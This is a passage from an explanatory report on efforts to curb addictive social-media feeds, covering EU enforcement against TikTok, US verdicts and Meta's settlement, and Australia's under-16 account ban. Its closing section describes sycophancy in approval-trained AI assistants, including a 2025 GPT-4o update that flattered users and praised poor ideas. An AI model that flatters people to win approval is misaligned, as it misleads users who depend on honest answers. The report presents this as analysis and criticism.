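But the ranking has not changed yet. The European Commission (2026) still described the "For You" finding as preliminary in its round-up of 30 November, and inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reported that the case against Meta's design was open in the first days of December. The newspaper counted 20 preliminary findings by the Commission under the Act and fines against three companies. Two of them, Temu and AliExpress, are online shops, and the third, X, was fined for reasons unrelated to how it ranks posts.

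The Commission fined X in December 2025, about 17 months after its preliminary finding in July 2024. It fined Temu about ten months after its preliminary finding. At the same pace, a decision on "For You" would come between September 2027 and April 2028, before any appeal. A child who was 13 when the case opened would by then be 16 or 17. Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It answers that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines. Commitments can be quicker. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that in November 2026 Meta agreed to let users report illegal content in two clicks, down from 11 to 20. That case still took two and a half years, and Meta had much less to lose than it would by giving up engagement ranking.

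Courts will scrutinise the evidence more closely than the press has. Officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and one said that investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Analysing videos can show what the feed delivers, but not how it affects viewers. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file, but outside scientists cannot. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a Verfassungsblog commentary on the Meta finding, calls the finding's legal basis "contestable" and describes the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic.

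The free-expression objection is also harder to dismiss here than in most cases about platforms. Officials stress that they are not asking TikTok to remove anything, but they chose lawful videos that break no rule, so they are in effect telling a company how often an adult may see lawful speech that the adult keeps watching. The US government has called the EU's regulation of technology companies censorship and threatened tariffs (Cyprus Mail, *Addictive TikTok charged with breaching EU rules*, 2026). The Commission's best reply is to emphasize stated preferences. A user who taps "not interested" has asked for less, and requiring TikTok to honor that request does not restrict users who want more. A ban on using watch time to recommend videos is harder to defend this way, because it also overrides users who are content to have their viewing guide the feed.

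Nobody knows whether either change would improve anyone's mental health. If TikTok dropped watch time only in the EU, researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in countries that kept the old formula, before and after the change, as Braghieri and his co-authors did with Facebook's spread across campuses. Creators would still make videos for both audiences, but everyone's feed in the EU would change at once, which was not possible in the 2020 election experiments. The comparison would need mood surveys from before the change, so someone would have to start collecting them while the case is still open.

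## Lawsuits over addictive design in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so Americans who say the feeds harmed them have had to sue under older laws, such as those on negligence, consumer deception and public nuisance. In 2026 some of these suits began to succeed. In March a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and YouTube for a young woman's depression, and in August Meta agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers and to pay a total of up to about $18 billion to nearly every state.

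### Suing over the product instead of the posts

Section 230 does not allow a family to hold a platform liable for a self-harm video that someone else posted. Plaintiffs' lawyers instead sue over features that the company designed, such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll. They chose this approach to get around Section 230, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

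The First Amendment's protection of speech is another obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as protected expression, but it did not decide whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Autoplay expresses no opinion, so plaintiffs can argue that a court may treat it like any other product feature.

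Courts accepted this approach gradually. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, the company behind Snapchat, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents argued that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases against the platforms, considered the disputed features one by one and allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks. But she held that Section 230 barred families from arguing that endless feeds, engagement-based algorithms or the lack of time limits and night blocks made the apps defective.

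Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state-court cases in Los Angeles, ruled more favorably for plaintiffs. On 5 November 2025 she rejected the companies' requests to dismiss the cases and sent them to a jury. She ruled that a company can be liable for its design if the design led users to harmful content, according to ZDNet Korea's *美 법원 "SNS 청소년 중독 소송, 정식 재판 간다* (2025).

Design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed holds people's attention only if they want to see the posts in it. During the Los Angeles trial, lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly objected that the questions were straying into content. In April 2026 the appeals court that had decided the Snap case held that Section 230 blocked Rohingya refugees' claims about Facebook's algorithms. The design theory is therefore strongest against features that do the same thing whatever the posts contain, and weakest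 against the ranking objective.

### What caused one person's illness

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old Californian whom the court identified as K.G.M., or Kaley. She said she had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively from a young age, and that this had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers had to persuade at least nine of the twelve jurors that, more likely than not, the companies had been negligent and their negligence was a substantial factor in her illness. Under California law, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be its only cause.

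Research on populations says little about one person. Among people who are depressed and have used a product, the share who would have been well without it is

$$\frac{R_1 - R_0}{R_1}$$

where $R_1$ is the rate of depression among users and $R_0$ is the rate the same people would have had without the product. In the study of Facebook's arrival on US campuses, the rise was equivalent to depression going from 25 to 27 students in every hundred, so Facebook would account for 2 cases in 27, or about 7%. Even if heavy use really doubles the risk of depression, it accounts for only half of heavy users' cases, which falls just short of "more likely than not". But the formula leaves out people who would have been ill anyway and became worse, and a jury can count them.

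Lawyers therefore rely on details of the plaintiff's own life. Kaley testified that she had spent all day on social media and got an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications. The defence suggested that alleged abuse by her parents had caused her problems, and questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). Under the substantial-factor test, jurors could find for her even if they believed the abuse had harmed her more than the apps had.

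The jury found for the plaintiff on 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury was not unanimous. It decided that both companies had been negligent, had failed to warn users of the risks, and had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's 70% share is $4.2 million and YouTube's share is $1.8 million. In June, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

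Meta appealed the jury verdict on 7 July, and YouTube appealed on 13 July. Meta says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued at the trial that it is not a social media platform (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

### New Mexico's two cases

New Mexico has won two much larger sums from Meta in separate cases. The state filed the first, over children's safety, in 2023. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users.

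Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence without a jury on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a claim that governments traditionally bring over blocked roads or polluted water. On 6 August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million to treat young people. According to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, he compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution.

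The order will last five years, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. It caps teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta must also pause notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from users under 18, and stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with children. Biedscheid refused the state's request to order changes to the algorithms. He did so because such an order could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) in The Piñon Post, a local political news site. Meta said it would appeal.

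New Mexico's other case, filed in 2021, arose from Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. It concerned Meta's public statements about privacy, hate speech and misinformation, not addictive design. On 25 September a jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading, and on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion.

That penalty is so large because of how the jury counted violations. According to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026), the jury based its count on the size of each statement's audience and found more than 43 million violations. That is about 1.7 million for each misleading statement, in a state of roughly 2.1 million people. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so Mathew calculated a penalty of more than $219 billion and then reduced it to $25 billion. Meta had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion. Its lawyer argued that the jury had not found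 that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them (Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta will appeal, and its chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to impose a "tax on speech" (The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*).

### The states' trial and the $18 billion

The federal case that 33 states brought jointly against Meta in October 2023 came to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey represented a larger group. According to a summary by AEI, a think tank, the states alleged that Meta had lied about its platforms' risks, used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

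Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta, testified that internal studies had found harmful experiences among young users at much higher rates than the company admitted in public. When the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, they accused him of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close the app, although few teenagers used it. Meta settled on 26 August, the day after Mosseri appeared and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. It admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

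The sums in headlines vary in what they include. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not sign.

Much of the money is not guaranteed, and some has nothing to do with teenagers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, added up the payment schedules in the main agreement and found a minimum of $12.19 billion, made up of $11.66 billion in guaranteed instalments, $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million to settle claims over Cambridge Analytica. Another $5.02 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do. Fortune (2026) found that the guaranteed amount in the states' press releases ranged from $12.1 billion to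 $12.7 billion.

Meta will pay over ten years. The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year, roughly one week of the company's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion.

### What Meta agreed to change

These are the main changes for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's Office, Meta and EPIC, a privacy group, sorted by the kind of correction:

| Kind of correction | Change | How it applies |
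|---|---|---|
| Access | Block on the apps from midnight to 6 am | By default; only a parent can lift it |
| Access | Limit of two hours a day | By default; only a parent can raise it |
| Access | System to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart | Within a year, to a set level of accuracy |
| Interface | Muted notifications at night and in school hours | By default |
| Interface | Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Automatic |
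| Interface | No like or reaction counts | By default |
| Interface | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Ban |
| Interface | Autoplay off | If the teenager or a parent chooses it |
| Exposure | Maintenance and improvement of existing content protections | Duty on Meta |
| Ranking objective | Newest-first feed without personalisation | If the teenager or a parent chooses it |

The time limit and the night block count as changes to access here because they shut teenagers out for part of the day. They are much stronger than Instagram's 2024 reminder to leave the app, which a teenager could ignore. The 2023 ruling had prevented families from pursuing them as product defects, so the states got more from the settlement than a product-defect claim would have given them. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford University, told NPR that some of the changes would have been hard to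 obtain through legislation.

Meta's settlement changes the ranking of posts least. Meta may still recommend posts by predicted engagement to every teenager who does not opt out, and the settlement does not remove infinite scroll. The Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group, raised this objection in the title of its statement, *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026). According to a European Commission official, only 0.2% of TikTok users in the EU choose the non-profiled feed. Meta's version could attract more users because parents can set it as the default for their children. But in MYST, Meta's own study of teenagers, parental supervision made no measurable difference to whether teenagers could control their use.

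An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes an auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, who can report directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. This gives the states internal information that researchers have lacked, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Béjar wants someone independent to measure the harm that young people experience, because an auditor could confirm that Meta had added every required feature without learning whether teenagers were better off.

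### Why $5 billion depends on rivals

If only Meta limits teenagers' time, they can switch to other apps. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, adults who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. A limit on Meta alone could therefore drive users away from the company without reducing anyone's time on social media. Biedscheid raised a similar concern in New Mexico, calling it "inequitable" to order age verification for Meta but not its competitors (CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)).

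The settlement deals with this by making some of its terms depend on what TikTok, YouTube and Snap do. Each company can meet the condition by settling on similar terms, coming under a law that imposes equivalent duties, or complying voluntarily with verification. If all three do, Meta must cut the default limit from two hours to one, lengthen the night block and pay the extra $5 billion. A new competitor could undo the condition if it had at least 5 million teenage users who spent 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

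Meta pays the states extra only if its rivals accept similar limits, so the states have a financial reason to pursue those companies. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, note that the deal could benefit Meta by bringing its competitors under the same rules while leaving its recommendation business largely intact. Within hours of the announcement, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections.

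Even if all four companies joined, a teenager could still use the hour allowed by each and spend four hours a day on their services. A limit on total time would have to work across companies, probably through the phone itself.

### The test cases that ended early

Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued the platforms, and judges try a few test cases first to guide the rest. Kaley's was the only Los Angeles test case to have reached a verdict by early November. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with another plaintiff, known as R.K.C., whose case was due for trial in August. R.K.C. then dropped the claims against Meta. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies.

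The next trial would have combined the claims of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. They said features such as autoplay and infinite scroll caused compulsive use that led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. shortly before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Snap was then the only remaining defendant, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was expected to testify. Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due (CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*), so there was no verdict.

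Sources close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company had settled for business reasons. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that a settlement limits a company's costs and keeps its executives off the witness stand and its documents out of public view. Neither a settlement nor R.K.C.'s withdrawal is good evidence of which side was right.

### Are the verdicts evidence of harm?

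That depends on what each court had to decide:

| Case | Who decided | What the decision established, unless an appeal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, K.G.M., $6 million | Jury | The companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's illness |
| New Mexico, child safety, $375 million | Jury | Meta misled people about young users' safety |
| New Mexico, child safety, $567 million | Judge | Meta's platforms harmed children across the state |
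| New Mexico, privacy, $25 billion | Jury and judge | Meta misled people about privacy and moderation |
| States' case, up to about $18 billion | Settlement | Nothing about harm |

The largest sums are the weakest evidence on whether feeds make teenagers ill. The $567 million ruling addresses the question most directly, since Biedscheid wrote that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" to the mental health crisis among the state's young people. But he was one judge weighing arguments on which researchers still disagree, and his ruling adds no measurements.

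The Los Angeles verdict should change people's minds less if juries would often reach it even when the apps had done no harm. Suppose jurors would side with a plaintiff like Kaley 70% of the time if the apps had contributed to her illness, and 40% of the time if they had not, out of sympathy for her or dislike of the companies. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the apps contributed should then raise it to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%. The 70% and 40% are invented, but any plausible figures would give a modest shift. The foreman said that the jury had stuck to the law. Another juror said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it" (KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)).

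Lawyers often compare these cases with the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, but by then scientists had known for decades that smoking causes cancer. The lawsuits over silicone breast implants are a less comfortable precedent, because they led to billions of dollars in verdicts and settlements before there was enough research to judge the claims. Dow Corning, a manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995 after thousands of women sued over diseases they blamed on its implants. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that implants caused those diseases.

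Trials provide better evidence about what companies knew, because courts can compel companies to hand over documents and executives to testify under oath. The states' lawsuit also shows that legal pressure can change a product, even if the alarm about teenagers is exaggerated. Meta accepted a default time limit nearly three years after the states sued and nearly seven years after Instagram's researchers raised the problem.

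## Age limits and account bans

Meta's settlement with the US states limits how long teenagers can use its apps each day. Australia has gone further and tried to stop children under 16 from having social media accounts. Its law, the first of its kind in the world, took effect on 10 December 2025. The law restricts who may have an account but does not change how posts are ranked.

### What the Australian law requires

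Companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube, though only a court can settle disputes over coverage. Children and parents face no penalties.

The law doesn't prescribe a way to check ages. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator told platforms to find and remove existing accounts, stop children from opening new ones or changing their stated age, and give users a fair way to appeal. It also said that asking users their age isn't enough on its own. The maximum fine was initially A$49.5 million.

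Children may still watch what a platform shows to logged-out users. A 14-year-old can do this on YouTube, but without an account she gets none of the protections that come with one, such as the private profile and message limits in Instagram's Teen Accounts. When she turns 16 she can sign up, and the software will rank her feed by the same objective as before.

### What changed in three months

The first figures, from eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), looked impressive and cover only the first half of December. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the platforms had restricted access to more than two accounts per child.

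Surveys found a much smaller change. eSafety, working with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, is following 4,121 children and one parent of each for two years. It surveyed them all just before the law took effect. The three-month follow-up in March and April 2026 was deliberately smaller, with results from 803 children aged 10 to 15.

| | Before the law | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
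| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agrees that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent is unaware of the child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The fall in accounts means that about 200,000 fewer children had an account, which is far below the 4.7 million accounts removed. The survey's method may partly explain the difference, because it counted only accounts on platforms that the child had used in the past four weeks. Platforms could have deleted many dormant or duplicate accounts without affecting the result. Some children may also have opened new accounts.

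Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Few of these children needed a technical workaround. The growth in parents who didn't know about their child's use appeared only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. Some children may have started hiding their use, or some parents may have assumed that the law had ended it.

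The children reported little or no change in wellbeing, but the survey could hardly have detected one. If the tenth of children who lost all their accounts each gained 0.2 SD, more than most experiments have found, the average gain across all the children would be 0.02 SD, and detecting it would take about 40,000 children in each group. The survey also had no comparison group. Children tend to use social media more as they get older, so the law may have reduced use by more than the before-and-after figures suggest.

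### The BMJ study

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used the law's age limit to form a comparison group. They recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and surveyed 408 of them again about three months later. Their method, regression discontinuity, compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. Someone two months short of 16 should resemble someone two months past it in most ways except being subject to the law. If the law works, the share who use social media every day should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

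They found insufficient evidence of a jump. The estimated gap in daily use was about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to count in that analysis. The researchers planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points, and call it underpowered. Newspapers could fairly report that the study found no effect, but it could not rule out a large one.

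In the simpler figures, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Subtracting one change from the other, as in the study of Facebook's arrival on campuses, suggests that the law reduced daily use by about 17 points. This estimate is rough because nobody knows why the older group's use rose, and use in the two groups may have been moving in different directions anyway. Turning 16 also brings other changes in Australia, such as the right to get a learner driver's licence.

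The design would also miss an effect on whole groups of friends, which is mainly what supporters of the ban hope for. A 15-year-old and a 16-year-old often share a classroom. If the law made social media less central to school life, both would use it less, and comparing them would show no difference.

### The case for waiting

Haidt and Bursztyn describe a trap in which people stay on an app because their friends do. The argument for a law that covers everyone is that an age limit lets them leave together. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose plan for his own state led to the national law, told CBS News that children would get around the ban, but less than they would without "a community standard" (CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*). The eSafety survey gives him some support, since the share of children who thought most of their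 peers used social media fell by 11 points, while actual use fell by only about 4.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that the law may do most for children under 8, who have not started using social media and so have no habit to break. They think its full effects may not be evident for a decade. This is plausible, but it means that no result in the next few years could refute the strongest argument for the ban.

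Supporters also say that the law has barely been enforced. By October 2026 the government had raised the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given eSafety the power to demand documents and question current and former employees. Anika Wells, the communications minister, expected eSafety to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to court, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. "The law is not failing," she said, and blamed the platforms. Britain's experience suggests that strict checks can work. Visits to pornographic websites there fell by 30–50% after age checks became compulsory. But sales of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose steeply, so some people were probably still visiting the sites without being counted in the British figures.

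### The case against the ban

Many children evade the law. Among under-16s in the BMJ study who still used restricted platforms, 15–19% used a fake account and 9–29% used someone else's, depending on their age. Only 2–3% used a VPN or similar tool. Data from Qustodio, which sells parental controls, showed in August that under-16s were using Instagram and TikTok more than before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won't let big tech have 'unfettered' access to kids*. Families who install such software are not typical, but the data are further evidence that the early ban did not reduce use much.

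Better enforcement would burden adults, because a platform can't identify 15-year-olds without judging other users' ages. If face scans wrongly judged 1% of 15 million adult users to be under 16, 150,000 people would have to show a document or lose their accounts. Privacy campaigners object that age checks make users prove their age when the law could instead require platforms to be safe for them, according to Biometric Update's *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability*.

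So far there is little evidence for critics' further warning that children will move to less moderated services. Use of Kick, a live-streaming site that the ban also covers, rose from 0.2% to 1.1% in the eSafety survey, or from about two children to nine. More children used Pinterest and BeReal, which the ban does not cover, and children used messaging apps and online games more often. In the BMJ study, at least a quarter of each age group said they spent more time on outdoor play and recreation, and far fewer said they spent less.

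Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a libertarian group, asked the High Court, Australia's highest, to strike the law down. Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech, but the court has long held that it implies a freedom of political communication. At the hearing on 3 November 2026, Reddit's lawyer called the ban "ill thought out" and a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government cited seven risks to children, including addictive use, lost sleep, depression and disordered eating (Biometric Update's *Australia's High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law*). The evidence linking social media to several of these risks is mostly correlational.

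Reddit's lawyer also argued that if particular features worried the government, it should regulate those, according to Head Topics' *Reddit challenges Australia teen social media ban in High Court*, a digest of news reports. No ruling had been reported by early December.

### From accounts to feeds

Three weeks later, on 25 November, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, including harm from their own features. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* puts the maximum fine at 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher. People who suffer harm can also sue. The law will take effect a year after passage, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*.

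Under Australia's most specific rule on ranking, planned in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and ask whether they want personalised recommendations in their default feed. This may work better than the EU's little-used non-profiled feed because platforms must ask every user, though much will depend on how they word the question. Users who choose the personalised feed will get the same ranking objective as before, unless the regulator can show that it causes foreseeable harm.

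Critics disagree about whether the law goes too far. In a commentary on the September draft, the University of Technology Sydney argued that it defined safety too narrowly to cover risks to elections or democracy, which the EU's Digital Services Act does cover (UTS (2026)). The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law an attack on free speech, and the US ambassador warned that large fines could push platforms to remove lawful posts. That warning applies to the duties about harmful content but has little force against the feed choice, which doesn't remove any posts.

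### Other countries

In June 2026 the British government announced a social media ban for under-16s that would go further than Australia's. Minister Kanishka Narayan said it would require "highly effective age assurance" from platforms instead of reasonable steps, according to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*. The UK ban would test whether stricter checks produce the results that Australia's early checks did not.

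France's National Assembly has passed a ban on accounts for under-15s, with provisions for parental consent. A 2023 French law also set the age at 15 but never took effect, because of doubts that it was compatible with EU law. Barnes and colleagues list Denmark, Spain, Poland, Slovenia and Malaysia among the countries considering limits. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would also set age limits, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

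### Why age came before ranking

Australian officials knew of an alternative to the age limit, which was to make companies responsible for managing risks across their systems. An official review of the country's online safety law concluded that such a duty was the only way to achieve lasting improvement (Office of Impact Analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*). Researcher Rys Farthing told a Senate committee that Australian policy focused on sorting users and content "rather than looking at how platforms engineer risk" (Parliament of Australia, *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*). Yet the age limit passed about a week after the government introduced it in late 2024, and the duty of care took two more years.

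An age limit is easier to write than a ranking rule because it needs only a number and a list of services. Lawmakers writing a ranking rule have to define engagement, anticipate how companies will respond, and decide what the feed should maximise instead. If a law capped the weight of watch time, for instance, a platform could reward finishing a video, which would favour many of the same videos.

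Compliance with an age limit is also easier to check than compliance with a ranking rule. An inspector can pose as a 13-year-old and try to open an account, and a survey can estimate how many children have one. To check a ranking rule, a regulator needs internal records, and the European Commission's TikTok case shows how slow that can be. Enforcing an age limit can still be slow, however. In Australia, children clearly still had accounts, but seven months after announcing its investigations, eSafety was still preparing its case that the companies had not taken reasonable steps.

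Parents already understand age limits from alcohol and driving, but few could explain what a weight in a ranking formula does. Wells defended the ban by saying that Australia did not abandon seatbelts when some people refused to wear them. But governments also required manufacturers to fit seatbelts in every car, for adults as well as children, and that requirement is closer to the duty of care than to the ban.

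There is also a reasonable case for restricting access first. Nobody has shown how much of any harm to teenagers comes from ranking, but a ban can be justified without knowing this because it covers messages from strangers and public like counts as well as the feed. Because it is so broad, it also cuts children off from the friends and support they find on these platforms. If Australian teenagers do become happier, researchers won't be able to tell from the ban alone whether ranking had been making them unhappy.

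## What the case implies for AI assistants trained on user approval

Few people can see what a ranking formula rewards, or what training rewards in AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers train assistants partly on signals of what people like, a practice known as approval optimisation. One known result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

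### How approval gets into an assistant

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the criteria the company uses to score answers, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

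Paid raters usually supply much of the scoring by comparing pairs of answers. From their choices, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters pick a flattering answer over a blunt one 60% of the time, the flattering answer scores about 0.41 higher. Training favours the higher score, so a slight preference among raters can lead the assistant to flatter users almost every time, unless another signal counteracts it.

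Users also vote directly by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Before releasing each new version, OpenAI runs a small A/B test and compares users' votes, their choices between two answers, and how they use the product. A version that people use more therefore has a better chance of release, even if nobody trained it to bring them back.

Developers weight and combine the signals, much as a platform does in its ranking formula. If a user describes a poor business plan, the model can point out its flaws or praise it.

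| Answer | Main signal | Approval signal | Total, approval weighted 0 | Total, weighted 0.3 | Total, weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

If two teams each propose adding 0.3 to the weight on approval, the honest answer still scores highest when they test either change alone, but not when they combine the two.

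User feedback affects assistants and feeds differently. A feed selects from posts that other people wrote, and a user's click can change what that user sees the same evening. An assistant writes its own answers, and users' votes change them only at the next update, which then reaches everyone. Developers can also check many answers without relying on approval, for example by running a program the assistant wrote, while platforms have no such check for a post like a holiday photograph.

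Remembering past conversations reduces the difference, because it lets an assistant adapt to one person. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### The argument over the comparison

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI" in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that their algorithms clearly capture people's short-term preferences, but keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preference. He put solving this problem ahead of making very capable AI cheap and widely available. By his standard, a thumbs-up click is also a poor guide to what users want in the long term, since they give it seconds after reading an answer.

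Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, worry more about the business behind AI than about how it is trained. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) argues that AI shares the five features that made social media harmful, which are advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. Sanders and Schneier think advertisements inside a conversation could do more damage than those in a feed, because a user cannot easily tell a good recommendation from a paid one. Of the five features, virality applies least to assistants, because nobody else sees a private chat unless the user shares it. Sanders and Schneier returned to the comparison in December 2025, in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*.

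The newsletter jasmi.news blames users' tastes as much as companies. It argues that most people choose whatever indulges them, so a sycophantic AI was inevitable, and that "psychological dependence" and user retention are the same thing. If that is right, a developer that follows user feedback can still harm its users.

OpenAI has rejected part of the comparison. In August 2025 it said that it measured ChatGPT's success by whether people got what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. It also said that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are a better measure than minutes of scrolling, but Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" filter to protect its number of visits.

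### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

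OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum. It later said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

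This is the strongest evidence from assistants for the iterative-deployment claim. The company found the failure within days, explained it in public and fixed the cause. Facebook took about two years to begin weakening its 2018 formula after its staff first saw problems with it.

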